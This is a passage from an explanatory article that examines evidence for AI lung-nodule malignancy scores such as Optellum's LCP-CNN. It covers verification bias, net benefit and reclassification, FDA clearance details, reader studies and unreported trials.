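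Requiring two years of scans also excludes some patients. Fuglsang, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark*, followed 43,209 adults with a newly diagnosed nodule. Only 74% had another chest CT within two years, and 12% died in that time. A study like the one in Heidelberg can include every patient with a cancer diagnosis but excludes patients with harmless nodules who had no further scans. This may be one reason why half of the Heidelberg patients had cancer.

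An older study of lung scans for blood clots shows how the choice of reference standard can change a result. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe 131 patients whose scans looked normal or nearly so. Of these, 57 had an angiogram, the preferred test, and the investigators followed the other 74 for a year instead. The negative predictive value was 91% in the patients who had an angiogram and 96% in all 131. The investigators concluded that the true value lay between the two, possibly closer to 96%.

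Pavlou and colleagues also report two estimates of the average effect of differential verification. Both used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. In one analysis, studies with differential verification had ratios 2.2 times as high as those in other studies (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.3), and in the other, 1.6 times as high (0.9 to 2.9). For a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, a factor of 2.2 would raise both to about 86%. These averages come from many kinds of test and cannot be used to correct a particular study. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* points out that the bias can go in either direction.

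Statistical corrections would not help much in Heidelberg. The best-known method, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that patients with the same software result have the disease equally often, whether or not they had the preferred test. Among nodules that Optellum's product did not flag, at least 53% of those with pathology were malignant. The method would therefore count more than half of the unflagged nodules in the follow-up group as cancers, although they had been stable for two years. The assumption fails because doctors chose whom to biopsy by looking at the nodule rather than using Optellum's score.

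De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard. Tokur and colleagues reported the AUC this way, but not specificity. If all 21 of Optellum's false alarms were among the 40 benign nodules with pathology, its specificity for those nodules would be 48%, compared with 89% overall. Readers cannot tell how close the real figure is to that lower limit. Studies should also explain how they chose between reference standards. In *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies*, 18 of 100 studies used more than one, and 12 of those did not explain the choice.

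### Are two years long enough?

The two-year rule relies on cancers growing faster than most benign nodules. Researchers measure growth by doubling time, the time a nodule takes to double in volume. *Solitary pulmonary nodule and 18F-FDG PET/CT. Part 1* gives a usual range of 20 to 300 days for malignant nodules. A nodule that has not doubled in two years has a doubling time of more than 730 days, well above that range.

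Some solid cancers grow more slowly. *Aggressiveness-guided nodule management for lung cancer screening in Europe* (Prokop, Schaefer-Prokop and colleagues, 2025) cites Korean data in which solid cancers had a median doubling time of 248 days but a maximum of 2,122. In *Risk factors for fast-growing lung cancers detected on chest CT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 59% of 454 solid cancers took 400 days or longer to double. That study probably overstates how common slow growth is, because it included only patients with two scans at least 180 days apart before diagnosis, and doctors would have diagnosed many fast-growing cancers sooner.

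Growth is also hard to see in a small nodule. When a nodule doubles in volume, its diameter increases by only 26%, so a 5-millimetre nodule grows to 6.3 millimetres. Prokop and colleagues assume that two manual measurements of the same nodule can differ by 1.5 millimetres because of measurement error. A radiologist who needs to see more than 1.5 millimetres of growth within two years will miss a 5-millimetre cancer that takes more than about 640 days to double in volume, or a 9-millimetre cancer that takes more than about 1,090 days. Software that measures volume is more precise and can detect slower growth. McCusker and colleagues warn that screening-detected solid cancers under 6 millimetres may show no growth for two years or more.

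*Subcentimeter lung nodules stable for 2 years at LDCT* (2014) tested the two-year rule directly by following 635 people in a Korean screening programme for five years. Of 1,037 solid nodules under 1 centimetre, 1,032 did not grow in the first two years, and none of those grew in the next three. This is reassuring for patients because it shows that a small, stable, solid nodule in a screening programme is very unlikely to be dangerous, although the risk was already low before follow-up began. The study provides little evidence about how many cancers a two-year rule would miss, because only one of the solid nodules was a known cancer.

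The rule is less reliable for ground-glass nodules. In the same study, two of the 59 that were stable for two years (3.4%) later proved to be cancer. In *The Growth of Screening-Detected Pure Ground-Glass Nodules Following 10 Years of Stability*, three of 76 grew after ten stable years. The Heidelberg study largely avoided this problem because it excluded pure ground-glass nodules and had only six benign part-solid ones. A study that includes ground-glass nodules needs longer follow-up.

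Mislabelled cancers cannot explain much of Optellum's high AUC in Heidelberg. If five of the 145 followed nodules (3.4%) were really cancers and had the five lowest scores in the study, correcting their labels would lower the AUC from 0.89 to 0.86, still far above 0.74. The choice of nodules for biopsy therefore matters much more than errors in the follow-up diagnoses. Calling the followed nodules "probable benign" would still be more accurate, and *Clinical Correlates of Incidental Probable Benign Pulmonary Nodules* prefers that term when there is no tissue diagnosis.

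### From a threshold to net benefit

In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which calculates net benefit across a range of thresholds. The threshold determines the weight given to a false positive.

Suppose a doctor orders a PET-CT for any patient whose risk of cancer is at least p. At a risk of exactly p, the doctor considers scanning and not scanning equally good. Let B be the benefit of scanning a patient who has cancer and H the harm of scanning one who does not. At the threshold, the expected benefit and harm are equal:

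p × B = (1 − p) × H

so H/B = p/(1 − p), which is the odds of the threshold risk. The total value of a strategy is the number of true positives (TP) times B, minus the number of false positives (FP) times H. Dividing by B and by the number of patients n gives

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1/9, so nine needless scans cancel out one cancer found. At 50%, the odds are 1, so one needless scan cancels out one cancer found. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example that derives the threshold from the relative harms. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as a needless invasive procedure, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

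Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain that a net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as finding seven cases per 100 patients with no false positives.

Unlike the AUC, net benefit changes when the predicted risks are wrong. For the five fictitious nodules in the opening example, halving the scores lowers net benefit at a 10% threshold from 0.36 to 0.18.

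Any strategy also has to compete with two that need no software. Acting on no one has a net benefit of 0, because there are no true or false positives. Acting on everyone finds every cancer but also produces the most false positives. Its net benefit is

prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × p/(1 − p)

A product that does worse than either of these is not worth using at that threshold, whatever its AUC.

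### The published figures, recalculated

At a threshold of 50%, Tokur and colleagues report a net benefit of 0.190 for the radiology reports and 0.227 for Aview. Both follow from the counts:

Radiology reports: 180/374 − 109/374 × 1 = 0.190

Aview: 179/374 − 94/374 × 1 = 0.227

For Optellum, the counts give 0.326, slightly more than the published 0.321. At a threshold of 20%, the difference is larger, with 0.368 from the counts and 0.424 in the article. For the published figures, the researchers fitted logistic regressions to convert each score or Lung-RADS category into a risk, then compared that risk with the threshold instead of keeping the cut-off at a score of 7. At a lower threshold, patients with lower scores also count as positive, so the software finds more cancers.

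This use of the scores is reasonable, but it depends on the fitted risks being accurate elsewhere. Tokur and colleagues report calibration slopes of 1.00 and intercepts close to 0, but they acknowledge that a logistic regression always gives these ideal values on the data used to fit it. After correcting a calibration curve for overfitting, they found an average error of only 0.022. That figure applies to the refitted risks in Heidelberg, not to the products as sold.

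The refitted risks would also need recalibrating where cancer is rarer. At a prevalence of 5%, a risk of 50% would fall to about 5%.

### The same cut-offs at 5% prevalence

A prevalence of 5% is realistic for patients under follow-up for a nodule. In Fuglsang and colleagues' Danish cohort, 4.7% had a lung cancer diagnosis within two years. The cohort included nodules of all sizes, and the diagnosis code may also have covered some larger shadows on the lung.

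To calculate net benefit at a new prevalence, Vickers and colleagues write the formula in terms of sensitivity and specificity:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × p/(1 − p)

The next table applies it at the British guideline's 10% threshold for PET-CT. The cut-offs stay where they were in Heidelberg.

| Who has the PET-CT | Net benefit in the study | Net benefit at 5% prevalence | Cancers found per 1,000 at 5% | False alarms per 1,000 at 5% |
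|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.450 | −0.056 | 50 | 950 |
| Flagged from radiology reports | 0.449 | −0.015 | 48 | 560 |
| Flagged by Aview | 0.451 | −0.006 | 47 | 483 |
| Optellum score above 7 | 0.376 | 0.026 | 38 | 108 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among the study's own patients, the Optellum cut-off is the worst of the four ways of choosing whom to scan, because it misses 46 cancers and false alarms carry little weight at this threshold. Scanning everyone is about as good as using Lung-RADS. At 5% prevalence, the order reverses, and the Optellum cut-off is the only one that does better than scanning no one.

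A cut-off has a higher net benefit than acting on no one only if its positive predictive value, the share of flagged nodules that are cancers, is above the threshold probability. At 5% prevalence, that share is 8% for the radiology reports and 26% for Optellum's product. A cut-off has a higher net benefit than acting on everyone only if the share of cancers among the unflagged nodules is below the threshold probability. In the study, 22% of the nodules that Optellum's product did not flag were malignant, so at a 10% threshold those patients also needed a PET-CT.

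The negative net benefit calculated for the radiology reports is probably too low. The calculation assumes that they would flag 59% of benign nodules in any hospital, as they did in Heidelberg. The reports would flag a smaller share in hospitals where more of the benign nodules are smaller than 8 millimetres. If they flagged fewer than 45% of benign nodules and sensitivity stayed the same, their net benefit would be positive. Smaller cancers, however, would lower sensitivity. The figures show how strongly a conclusion can depend on prevalence, but they are not predictions of what any of these products would achieve in Denmark.

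Net benefit can also be expressed as procedures avoided. At 5% prevalence, a hospital that used the Optellum cut-off instead of scanning everyone would do 842 fewer needless PET-CTs per 1,000 patients, but would miss 12 cancers. At a 10% threshold, each missed cancer counts as much as nine needless scans, which leaves a net reduction of about 733 scans. Whether a hospital would accept 12 missed cancers depends on what happens to those patients next. If they stay under CT surveillance, doctors may still find most of the cancers in time.

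### Choosing the thresholds before the analysis

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold for each strategy. Researchers need to decide which thresholds matter before they look at the curve. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking doctors how many procedures they would do to find one case. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10%. The answers will differ because patients have different priorities and doctors differ in how readily they intervene, so the result is a range of thresholds.

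For lung nodules, the range depends on the action. The guidelines discussed earlier put the threshold at 1.5% for an earlier CT, at 5% or 10% for a PET-CT, and at 65% or 70% for surgery. A study should name the intended action and report the matching range, for instance 5% to 15% for PET-CT.

Tokur and colleagues give net benefit in the text at thresholds of 20%, 30%, 50% and 70%, but do not say which action these thresholds refer to. A 50% threshold means that a needless intervention is as bad as a missed cancer, which is hard to defend if the intervention is a scan. They conclude that Optellum's product has the greatest benefit at most clinically relevant thresholds. That may be true of its refitted risks in their cohort, but it does not establish whether a doctor should use a score above 7 to decide on a PET-CT. In the discussion, they also attribute a net benefit to the Siemens product,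 although it gives no malignancy result.

The next table follows the fixed cut-offs across several thresholds, again at 5% prevalence.

| Threshold | Act on everyone | Radiology reports | Aview | Optellum above 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| 10% | −0.056 | −0.015 | −0.006 | 0.026 |
| 30% | −0.357 | −0.192 | −0.160 | −0.008 |

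At 2%, where the decision might be whether to do an earlier CT, the three cut-offs are almost equally good. From 5% to 10%, the Optellum cut-off is clearly the best. At 30%, acting on no one is better than using any of them, so a hospital should not send patients for an invasive procedure based only on a score above 7. A higher cut-off might work at 30%, but the article does not give the counts needed to test one.

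The threshold for acting depends on the harms of missing a cancer and of intervening needlessly, not on how well the software performs. Readers of the table often conclude that doctors should act at 5% to 10% because the software does well there, which Vickers and colleagues call a fundamental misunderstanding.

### Objections to decision curves

Vickers and colleagues answer the objection that nobody knows the right threshold by arguing that doctors need one to use any risk score, because a doctor who cannot tell whether 40% is high or low cannot act on it. People need to agree only on a reasonable range, not an exact number. If one strategy is best across the whole range, the choice is clear. If the best strategy changes within the range, the software's value is unproven or limited to patients with certain preferences.

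Another objection is that the formula contains nothing about treatment. The reply is that the threshold takes it into account. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients and lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only at a risk of 10% or more. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. This reply is less convincing for lung nodules, because a single threshold gives finding an early lesion that would have stayed harmless the same value as finding an invasive tumour. Researchers could repeat the analysis, counting only invasive cancers as true positives and choosing a threshold for them.

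Statisticians disagree about confidence intervals. Vickers and colleagues argue that they matter little for choosing between strategies. A person in a hurry who can take either of two buses should choose the one that has been faster on average, even if the difference is not statistically significant. This makes sense when both options are already available and cost the same. A hospital that has to buy and install software may reasonably want stronger evidence, and Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals can help show whether more research is needed. For the Optellum cut-off at 5% prevalence and a 10% threshold, the approximate 95% interval is 0.020 to 0.032, so chance is a smaller concern than the unusual mix of patients.

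It is also unclear how large a difference in net benefit has to be to matter. In theory any gain is worth having, but the formula leaves out the cost and effort of using the software. Researchers can account for these by subtracting a "test harm", based on how many patients a doctor would be willing to test with a perfect product to find one cancer. If the answer is 200, they subtract 1/200, or 0.005, which would reduce Optellum's 0.026 to 0.021. For software that analyses an existing scan, the harm to the patient is small, but someone still has to pay for it and read the results.

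Calculating net benefit requires only one assumption, the threshold, whereas a full decision analysis requires separate estimates of survival, complications and costs. This simplicity is the method's main attraction and also its main limit. Vickers and colleagues consider the method sufficient when its result is clear, for instance when a model has no benefit at any reasonable threshold, and suggest the fuller analysis otherwise. Neither method can show whether doctors would follow the score, since both assume that they do.

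## The LCP-CNN score: from reclassified nodules to patients' outcomes

In Heidelberg, Optellum's score ranked nodules better than Lung-RADS did, and acting on it could have helped doctors at some thresholds. These results don't show whether patients do better when their doctors see the score. Researchers have tested the score since at least 2018 under the name LCP-CNN (Lung Cancer Prediction Convolutional Neural Network), and hospitals already use it widely. In June 2026 Optellum announced in Vietnam Investment Review's *Optellum surpasses 250 clinical sites and 3 million cases* that it had passed 250 clinical sites and that Medicare, the US public insurer, pays for the score.

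### The 2020 study and its reclassified nodules

For *Assessing the Accuracy of a Deep Learning Method* (2020), Massion, Antic and colleagues trained the network on NLST scans and tested it on patients from Vanderbilt and Oxford. Some of the researchers worked for Optellum. Piskorski, Debic and colleagues, who later tested the score themselves, report in *Malignancy risk stratification for pulmonary nodules* (2025) that the AUC in the 2020 study was 0.92. The journal that published the study also published Wilson's letter about it, *Risk-Stratifying Pulmonary Nodules* (2021).

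Massion and colleagues also tested whether the score sorts nodules into more suitable risk groups than the Mayo model, using the American College of Chest Physicians' thresholds of 5% for PET and 65% for surgery. They report a net reclassification of 0.34 at Vanderbilt and 0.30 at Oxford for ruling cancer in, and of 0.33 and 0.58 for ruling it out.

Net reclassification counts the patients who cross a threshold when a new model replaces an old one:

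net reclassification = (malignant moved up − malignant moved down) / all malignant + (benign moved down − benign moved up) / all benign

Take a fictitious clinic with 1,000 nodules, 100 of them malignant, and a threshold of 65%.

| | Moved above 65% | Moved below 65% | Net moves in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 malignant nodules | 30 | 5 | 25 (25%) |
| 900 benign nodules | 90 | 27 | −63 (−7%) |

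The net reclassification is 0.25 − 0.07, or 0.18.

The net reclassification index adds a share of cancers to a share of benign nodules, so it can be as high as 2 and is not a share of patients. Massion and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their abstract that the score can correctly reclassify nodules in "more than a third of cancers and benign nodules". An index of 0.34 could mean that the score moved 34% of cancers to a higher risk category and made no difference to benign nodules, or that it moved up 50% of cancers and 16% of benign nodules. Two of the four published values are also below a third.

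### Why a positive figure can hide a worse result

In the fictitious clinic, using the new model leads to surgery for 25 more patients with cancer and 63 more without cancer. A doctor who operates only when the probability of cancer is above 65% considers a needless operation 1.86 times (0.65/0.35) as bad as failing to operate on a cancer. By that standard, the 63 needless operations are as bad as failing to operate on 117 cancers, and only 25 more cancers are operated on. Net benefit therefore falls by 0.092, even though net reclassification is positive.

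The two measures give different results because they weight errors differently. With a single threshold, net reclassification equals the change in sensitivity plus the change in specificity, so 1% of the cancers counts as much as 1% of the benign nodules. In this clinic, where the prevalence of cancer is 10%, one cancer therefore counts as much as nine benign nodules, whatever the doctor is deciding. Net benefit uses the same weight only if the threshold is also 10%.

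Piskorski and colleagues' study shows the disagreement in real patients. They compared LCP-CNN with Brock on 422 nodules, 105 of them malignant, from 297 patients at a chest hospital in Heidelberg. The AUC was 0.92 for LCP-CNN and 0.88 for Brock. They counted LCP-CNN scores of 5 to 10 as a risk above 5%, and scores of 8 to 10 as a risk above 65%. *Influence of CT dose reduction on AI-driven malignancy estimation*, another study of the same software, cites a proposal to start the top group at 9, so the table also includes that version. The last two columns were calculated from the published counts.

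| Threshold and LCP-CNN cut-off | Malignant flagged, Brock | Malignant flagged, LCP-CNN | Benign flagged, Brock | Benign flagged, LCP-CNN | Net reclassification | Change in net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, score 5 or more | 96 | 102 | 113 | 142 | −0.03 | +0.011 |
| 65%, score 8 or more | 1 | 79 | 0 | 37 | +0.63 | +0.022 |
| 65%, score 9 or more | 1 | 58 | 0 | 13 | +0.50 | +0.078 |

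At a 5% threshold, LCP-CNN finds six more cancers than Brock but raises 29 more false alarms. Its net reclassification is slightly worse than Brock's because those false alarms are a larger share of the benign nodules than the six cancers are of the malignant ones. But a doctor with a 5% threshold would accept 19 false alarms to find one more cancer, and LCP-CNN raises only about five for each. At a 65% threshold, net reclassification is better with the cut-off at 8, but net benefit is far higher with the cut-off at 9, because only 21 of the 45 nodules that scored 8 were malignant (47%), too few to justify surgery at that threshold.

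Miscalibration can distort the figure even more. Brock's predicted risks averaged 11.8% in this cohort, although 25% of the nodules were malignant. One reason may be that the researchers had no family history for 136 patients and assumed it was negative. Because its predicted risks were so low, Brock put only one cancer above 65%, and any model that predicted higher risks would have gained a large net reclassification.

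Brock ranked the nodules much better than that suggests. At a cut-off of 15%, it flagged 74 malignant nodules and 38 benign ones, nearly the same as LCP-CNN's 79 and 37. With Brock at this cut-off, LCP-CNN's net reclassification falls from 0.63 to 0.05. Choosing 15% with hindsight favours Brock a little, but most of the 0.63 clearly came from the scale of Brock's predicted risks. The values from Vanderbilt and Oxford may include a similar effect, since the accuracy of Mayo's predicted risks varies between populations. Researchers can avoid the problem by recalibrating both models before comparing them.

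### What Optellum told the FDA

Optellum applied for US clearance in August 2020 and received it in March 2021, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. For 510(k) clearance, a company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Optellum chose QuantX, which scores possible breast cancers on MRI scans, so clearance did not depend on outperforming Brock or Mayo. The rules for this type of software did require a test of the algorithm alone and a reader study.

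According to Optellum's summary of its application, reproduced in Innolitics' *Optellum Virtual Nodule Clinic, Optellum software, Optellum platform*, the company set a minimum AUC of 0.8 for the algorithm, which reached 0.867 (95% confidence interval 0.811 to 0.916) on 300 cases, half of them malignant. Of the nodules used for training, 8% were malignant, 95% came from screening and 95% from the United States.

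Despite that training, the clearance covers only incidental nodules, not those found in screening. The nodules must be solid or part-solid and measure 5 to 30 millimetres, and patients must be aged 35 or over and have no more than five nodules. The summary also describes the intended patients as smokers or former smokers, but the formal indication does not include this restriction.

Piskorski and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the score could be useful in screening programmes. Their evidence comes from a "screening cohort" of 148 patients whose age and smoking history would have qualified them for screening. The published rates imply that 70 of these patients' 206 nodules (34%) were malignant, roughly ten times the share of people with cancer in Vanderbilt's actual screening programme.

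The network produces a number between 0 and 1, which the software converts to a whole-number score from 1 to 10. According to the summary, this score "is not a probability of malignancy". Beside it, the doctor sees a chart with the share of nodules at each score that are malignant, in a population where 30% of all nodules are malignant. The next table compares these shares with the results in Heidelberg. It also gives the shares recalculated for a prevalence of 5%, using the odds correction described earlier.

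| Score | Share malignant shown by the software | Observed in Heidelberg | Recalculated for 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.2 to 0.8% | 0 of 136 | 0.1% or less |
| 4 | 2% | 3 of 42 (7%) | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 4 of 51 (8%) | 0.7% |
| 6 | 15% | 6 of 44 (14%) | 2% |
| 7 | 34% | 13 of 33 (39%) | 6% |
| 8 | 64% | 21 of 45 (47%) | 18% |
| 9 | 84% | 19 of 27 (70%) | 39% |
| 10 | 93% | 39 of 44 (89%) | 62% |

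The software's figures fit the Heidelberg patients fairly well, as they should at a prevalence of 25%. At a prevalence of 5%, close to that in the Danish cohort, even a score of 10 would mean a probability of cancer below the 65% threshold for surgery. A doctor who relied on the 93% figure would be far too confident. The correction for prevalence is approximate, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

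### Twelve readers and 300 scans

*AI aids CT lung screening by assessing suspicious lung nodules* (Ridley, 2022) describes a reader study led by Anil Vachani of the University of Pennsylvania. Its size and results match those of the reader study in Optellum's application, so they are almost certainly the same study. Six radiologists and six lung specialists assessed 300 scans, each with one nodule. For each scan, they estimated the risk of cancer from 0 to 100 and chose the next step, such as another CT, a biopsy or surgery. They then saw the LCP-CNN score and could change both answers.

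Agreement between readers is given as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| | Before seeing the score | After seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity at a 5% risk | 94.1% | 97.9% |
| Sensitivity at a 65% risk | 52.3% | 63.1% |
| Agreement on risk at the 5% threshold | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Agreement on risk at the 65% threshold | 0.54 | 0.71 |
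| Agreement on the next step | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The average reader rated about nine of the 150 cancers in the set below 5% without the score and about three with it. Specificity also improved at both thresholds, so the readers did not simply raise all their estimates. AUC rose for every reader, including some with more than ten years of experience, whereas the readers in the DeepFAN trial had at most five.

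The score changed the readers' risk estimates more than it changed their plans. Agreement on the next step rose by only 0.08, perhaps because doctors who agree on a nodule's risk still differ in how readily they would biopsy it. Greater agreement alone is also weak evidence of improvement, since twelve readers who see the same score will tend to move towards it even when it is wrong.

Several features of the study make it hard to predict what would happen in a clinic. Half of the nodules were malignant, and each reader first practised on 20 cases and learned the diagnosis after each one. The readers did not know the patients' age or smoking history, which a doctor in a clinic would know, so the score may add less there. Each reader also gave the second answer right after the first, so a second look at the scan may account for some of the gain. The DeepFAN trial's design avoided this problem.

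Readers who chose a biopsy on the study form also did not have to discuss it with a patient, and nobody had a biopsy as a result. The study therefore cannot show how many procedures the score would prevent, or whether it would lead to an earlier diagnosis.

### Emphysema, scarred lungs and scan dose

Lung disease could cause errors in a classifier that relies on the tissue around a nodule. Piskorski and colleagues looked separately at patients with emphysema, in which the walls of the air sacs break down, and patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lung.

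| Patients | Malignant nodules | Benign nodules | AUC, LCP-CNN | AUC, Brock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 297 | 105 | 317 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 136 with emphysema | 47 | 155 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 47 with interstitial lung disease | 8 | 72 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The numbers of nodules in the last two rows were calculated from the published rates. The researchers conclude that the score works regardless of underlying lung disease. This is plausible for emphysema, but they compared patients who had emphysema with the whole cohort, which includes those patients. Comparing them with patients without emphysema would have been a stricter test.

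Eight cancers are too few to support the same conclusion for patients with interstitial lung disease. At a cut-off of 8, LCP-CNN flagged five of them, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 25% to 92%. The score could miss most cancers in these patients, and a study of this size might not reveal the problem.

The study is also less representative than the paper suggests. It describes its exclusion criteria as minimal, but the analysis included only 297 of the initial 1,010 scans because it followed the restrictions in Optellum's clearance.

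Lower radiation doses make CT images grainier, which could change a score. *Influence of CT dose reduction on AI-driven malignancy estimation* examines this using three risk groups (scores of 1 to 4, 5 to 8, and 9 or 10). In Heidelberg, 165 of the 422 nodules (39%) scored 4, 5, 8 or 9, one point away from a different group. To show that the software is robust at lower doses, researchers therefore need to count how many nodules change group, and in which direction, not just check that the average score stays the same. Optellum's reader study also included sub-analyses by dose, slice thickness and image reconstruction method.

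### Patients already booked for a biopsy

The score could do the most immediate good by sparing patients with benign nodules a biopsy. Chen, Deppen and colleagues (2025), in *Radiomic 'Stress Test'*, tested it on 321 consecutive nodules biopsied at one referral centre, of which 196 were malignant. LCP-CNN had an AUC of 0.67 and the Mayo model 0.69, so the score's advantage over Mayo disappeared. LCP-CNN's drop from 0.92 fits the pattern in Mainz and among the biopsied nodules in Heidelberg.

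The researchers then combined LCP-CNN with the patient's age, whether the nodule was spiculated and whether it was in an upper lobe. The combined model had an AUC of 0.75. They chose these variables by a statistical procedure, and if they tested the model on the same patients, the 0.75 is probably somewhat too high.

For benign nodules, Chen and colleagues report a "clinical" net reclassification of 0.36, which considers only patients whom the old model put in the intermediate group. This figure is based on a small number of patients. The combined model moved eight benign nodules, or 6% of all the benign nodules in the study, from intermediate to low risk (below 10%). Encouragingly, it moved no cancers to low risk. But with only eight nodules, the true share of cancers among those moved to low risk could still be as high as 31% (the upper 95% limit), and few doctors would cancel a biopsy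 on that evidence.

### Trials that have not yet reported

Ye and colleagues argue that this kind of software should be judged by whether it gives doctors information they can act on, beyond what existing models and guidelines provide. Only a study in which the score affects care can test that directly.

Two American trials are randomising patients to usual care with or without the LCP-CNN score. *Assessing a biomarker platform for stratifying indeterminate pulmonary nodules* (Antic, Barón and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol of SPOT IT, which began enrolling in October 2024. *Assessment of a Radiomics-based Computer-Aided Diagnosis Tool for Pulmonary Nodules (ARCADES)* (Bradshaw, Gupta and Roger, 2025) reports on the progress of ARCADES, which is under way at the University of Pennsylvania. In Britain, the Health Research Authority's *DOLCE* page describes a study of the score's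 effect on services, costs and patients. DOLCE follows patients prospectively but does not randomise them, and its protocol calls it non-interventional. Any benefit will therefore have to be estimated from what doctors would have done.

| | SPOT IT | ARCADES | DOLCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | randomised | randomised | observational |
| Planned size | about 400 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Nodule size | 8 to 30 mm | 8 to 30 mm | 5 to 30 mm |
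| Status | enrolling, completion expected in April 2027 | 101 enrolled by September 2025 | listed as recruiting |

None of the three has published results. As of early December 2026, no randomised trial of a nodule classifier appears to have reported whether a malignancy score changes management, shortens the time to diagnosis, prevents unnecessary procedures or leads to missed cancers. Optellum has announced that its software reduces the time to recommended treatment, but a company announcement is weaker evidence than a trial.

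The main outcome in both American trials is whether the first decision was appropriate. In SPOT IT, that means surveillance for a nodule that turns out to be benign, and further tests or treatment for one that turns out to be malignant. This outcome is easy to count, but it gives a needless biopsy and a delayed cancer diagnosis equal weight, much as net reclassification doesn't account for the doctor's threshold. It also depends on hindsight, so a biopsy of a nodule with a 60% risk of cancer can be reasonable and still count as inappropriate if the nodule is benign.

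The secondary outcomes are closer to what matters to patients. SPOT IT will count unnecessary invasive procedures and measure the time to cancer diagnosis. ARCADES will record outcomes including adverse events and costs, according to Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations. Neither trial is large. If 70% of first decisions are right under usual care, a trial of 400 patients has about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 82%, and it could easily miss a smaller one. It is much less likely to detect a difference in a rare outcome, such as cancer spreading because a low score delayed treatment.

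ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a different kind of AI, which helps to find nodules but does not score their malignancy. The participants had no symptoms and had paid for or arranged their own health check-up. Radiologists found nodules in 52.9% of those whose scans they read with AI and 32.6% of the others, and recommended more follow-up scans in the AI group. Doctors diagnosed no lung cancers in either group during the reported follow-up. The trial shows that better performance on a radiologist's task can mean more scans for patients with no evident benefit so far.

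### The cost of watching less closely

A low malignancy score reduces scanning only if doctors respond by following the nodule less closely. The cluster-randomised trial in Ryu's report bears on whether that is safe, as it failed to show that less intensive follow-up of small nodules was noninferior. Its design matches that of Watch the Spot, a trial funded by the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI). Speakers on ReachMD said Watch the Spot included 24 sites and almost 35,000 patients, with nodules of up to 15 millimetres, most of them between 5 and 7.

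The main outcome in PCORI's *Pragmatic Trial of More versus Less Intensive Strategies for Active Surveillance* is the number of cancerous nodules that grow beyond 2 centimetres within two years. Cancers caught below that size have a good chance of cure, so the outcome measures what a patient could lose by waiting. The result leaves the safety of fewer scans unproven, though it does not prove that they cause harm.

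The trial also did not use a classifier to decide who should have fewer scans. LCP-CNN might identify patients who can safely have fewer. In Heidelberg, none of the 136 nodules with a score of 1 to 3 was malignant, but that result is compatible with a cancer rate of up to 2.2%. The Heidelberg researchers also based most benign diagnoses on repeat scans that showed no growth, so the study cannot show what would have happened without those scans.

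To find out, researchers would have to randomise patients with low scores to the usual schedule or a lighter one. Such a trial would need to be very large. If about 1.1% of the nodules in Watch the Spot were malignant, as in the two Dutch hospitals, its 35,000 patients had roughly 385 cancers, and only some of these would have grown past 2 centimetres. Cancers would be even rarer among patients chosen for their low scores.

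## How often published studies leave these checks out, and what reporting guidelines ask for

Trials that could show whether patients benefit are still running, so hospitals have to judge nodule classifiers by published accuracy studies. Several reviews have counted what these studies report. Most of the studies leave out calibration and net benefit, and some of the reviews overlook basic facts about the nodules.

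### What the reviews counted

The largest count comes from *Disentangling Lung-Cancer CT/LDCT AI* (Das, 2026), an evidence map (a survey that records what studies report without pooling their results). Das searched five databases in August 2026 and included 278 peer-reviewed studies of AI for lung cancer on CT. Of these, 216 dealt with finding, outlining or classifying existing lesions, and the other 62 predicted future cancer or outcomes such as survival.

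*A Systematic Review of AI Performance in Lung Cancer Detection* (Cheo, Ong and Ting, 2025) examined 14 studies, eight of which classified nodules. The table also includes the 2024 meta-analysis of 17 studies that externally tested deep learning models and two counts of reference standards, all described earlier.

| What was missing or unclear | Studies | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Enough detail to judge whether the study applies to the question | 86 of 216 | Das |
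| How patients were selected | 9 of 17 | 2024 meta-analysis |
| CT settings | 6 of 14 | Cheo and colleagues |
| Confirmed diagnoses (the papers used LIDC-IDRI, labelled mostly by opinion) | 40 of 53 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Why the study used more than one reference standard (tests of all kinds) | 12 of 18 | *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* |
| A test on outside data | 199 of 278 | Das |
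| Calibration | 222 of 278 | Das |
| A decision curve | 241 of 278 | Das |

None of these reviews counted how many studies give nodule size or type separately for malignant and benign nodules. The closest figure is from the 2024 meta-analysis, which reports that none of its datasets considered ground-glass nodules.

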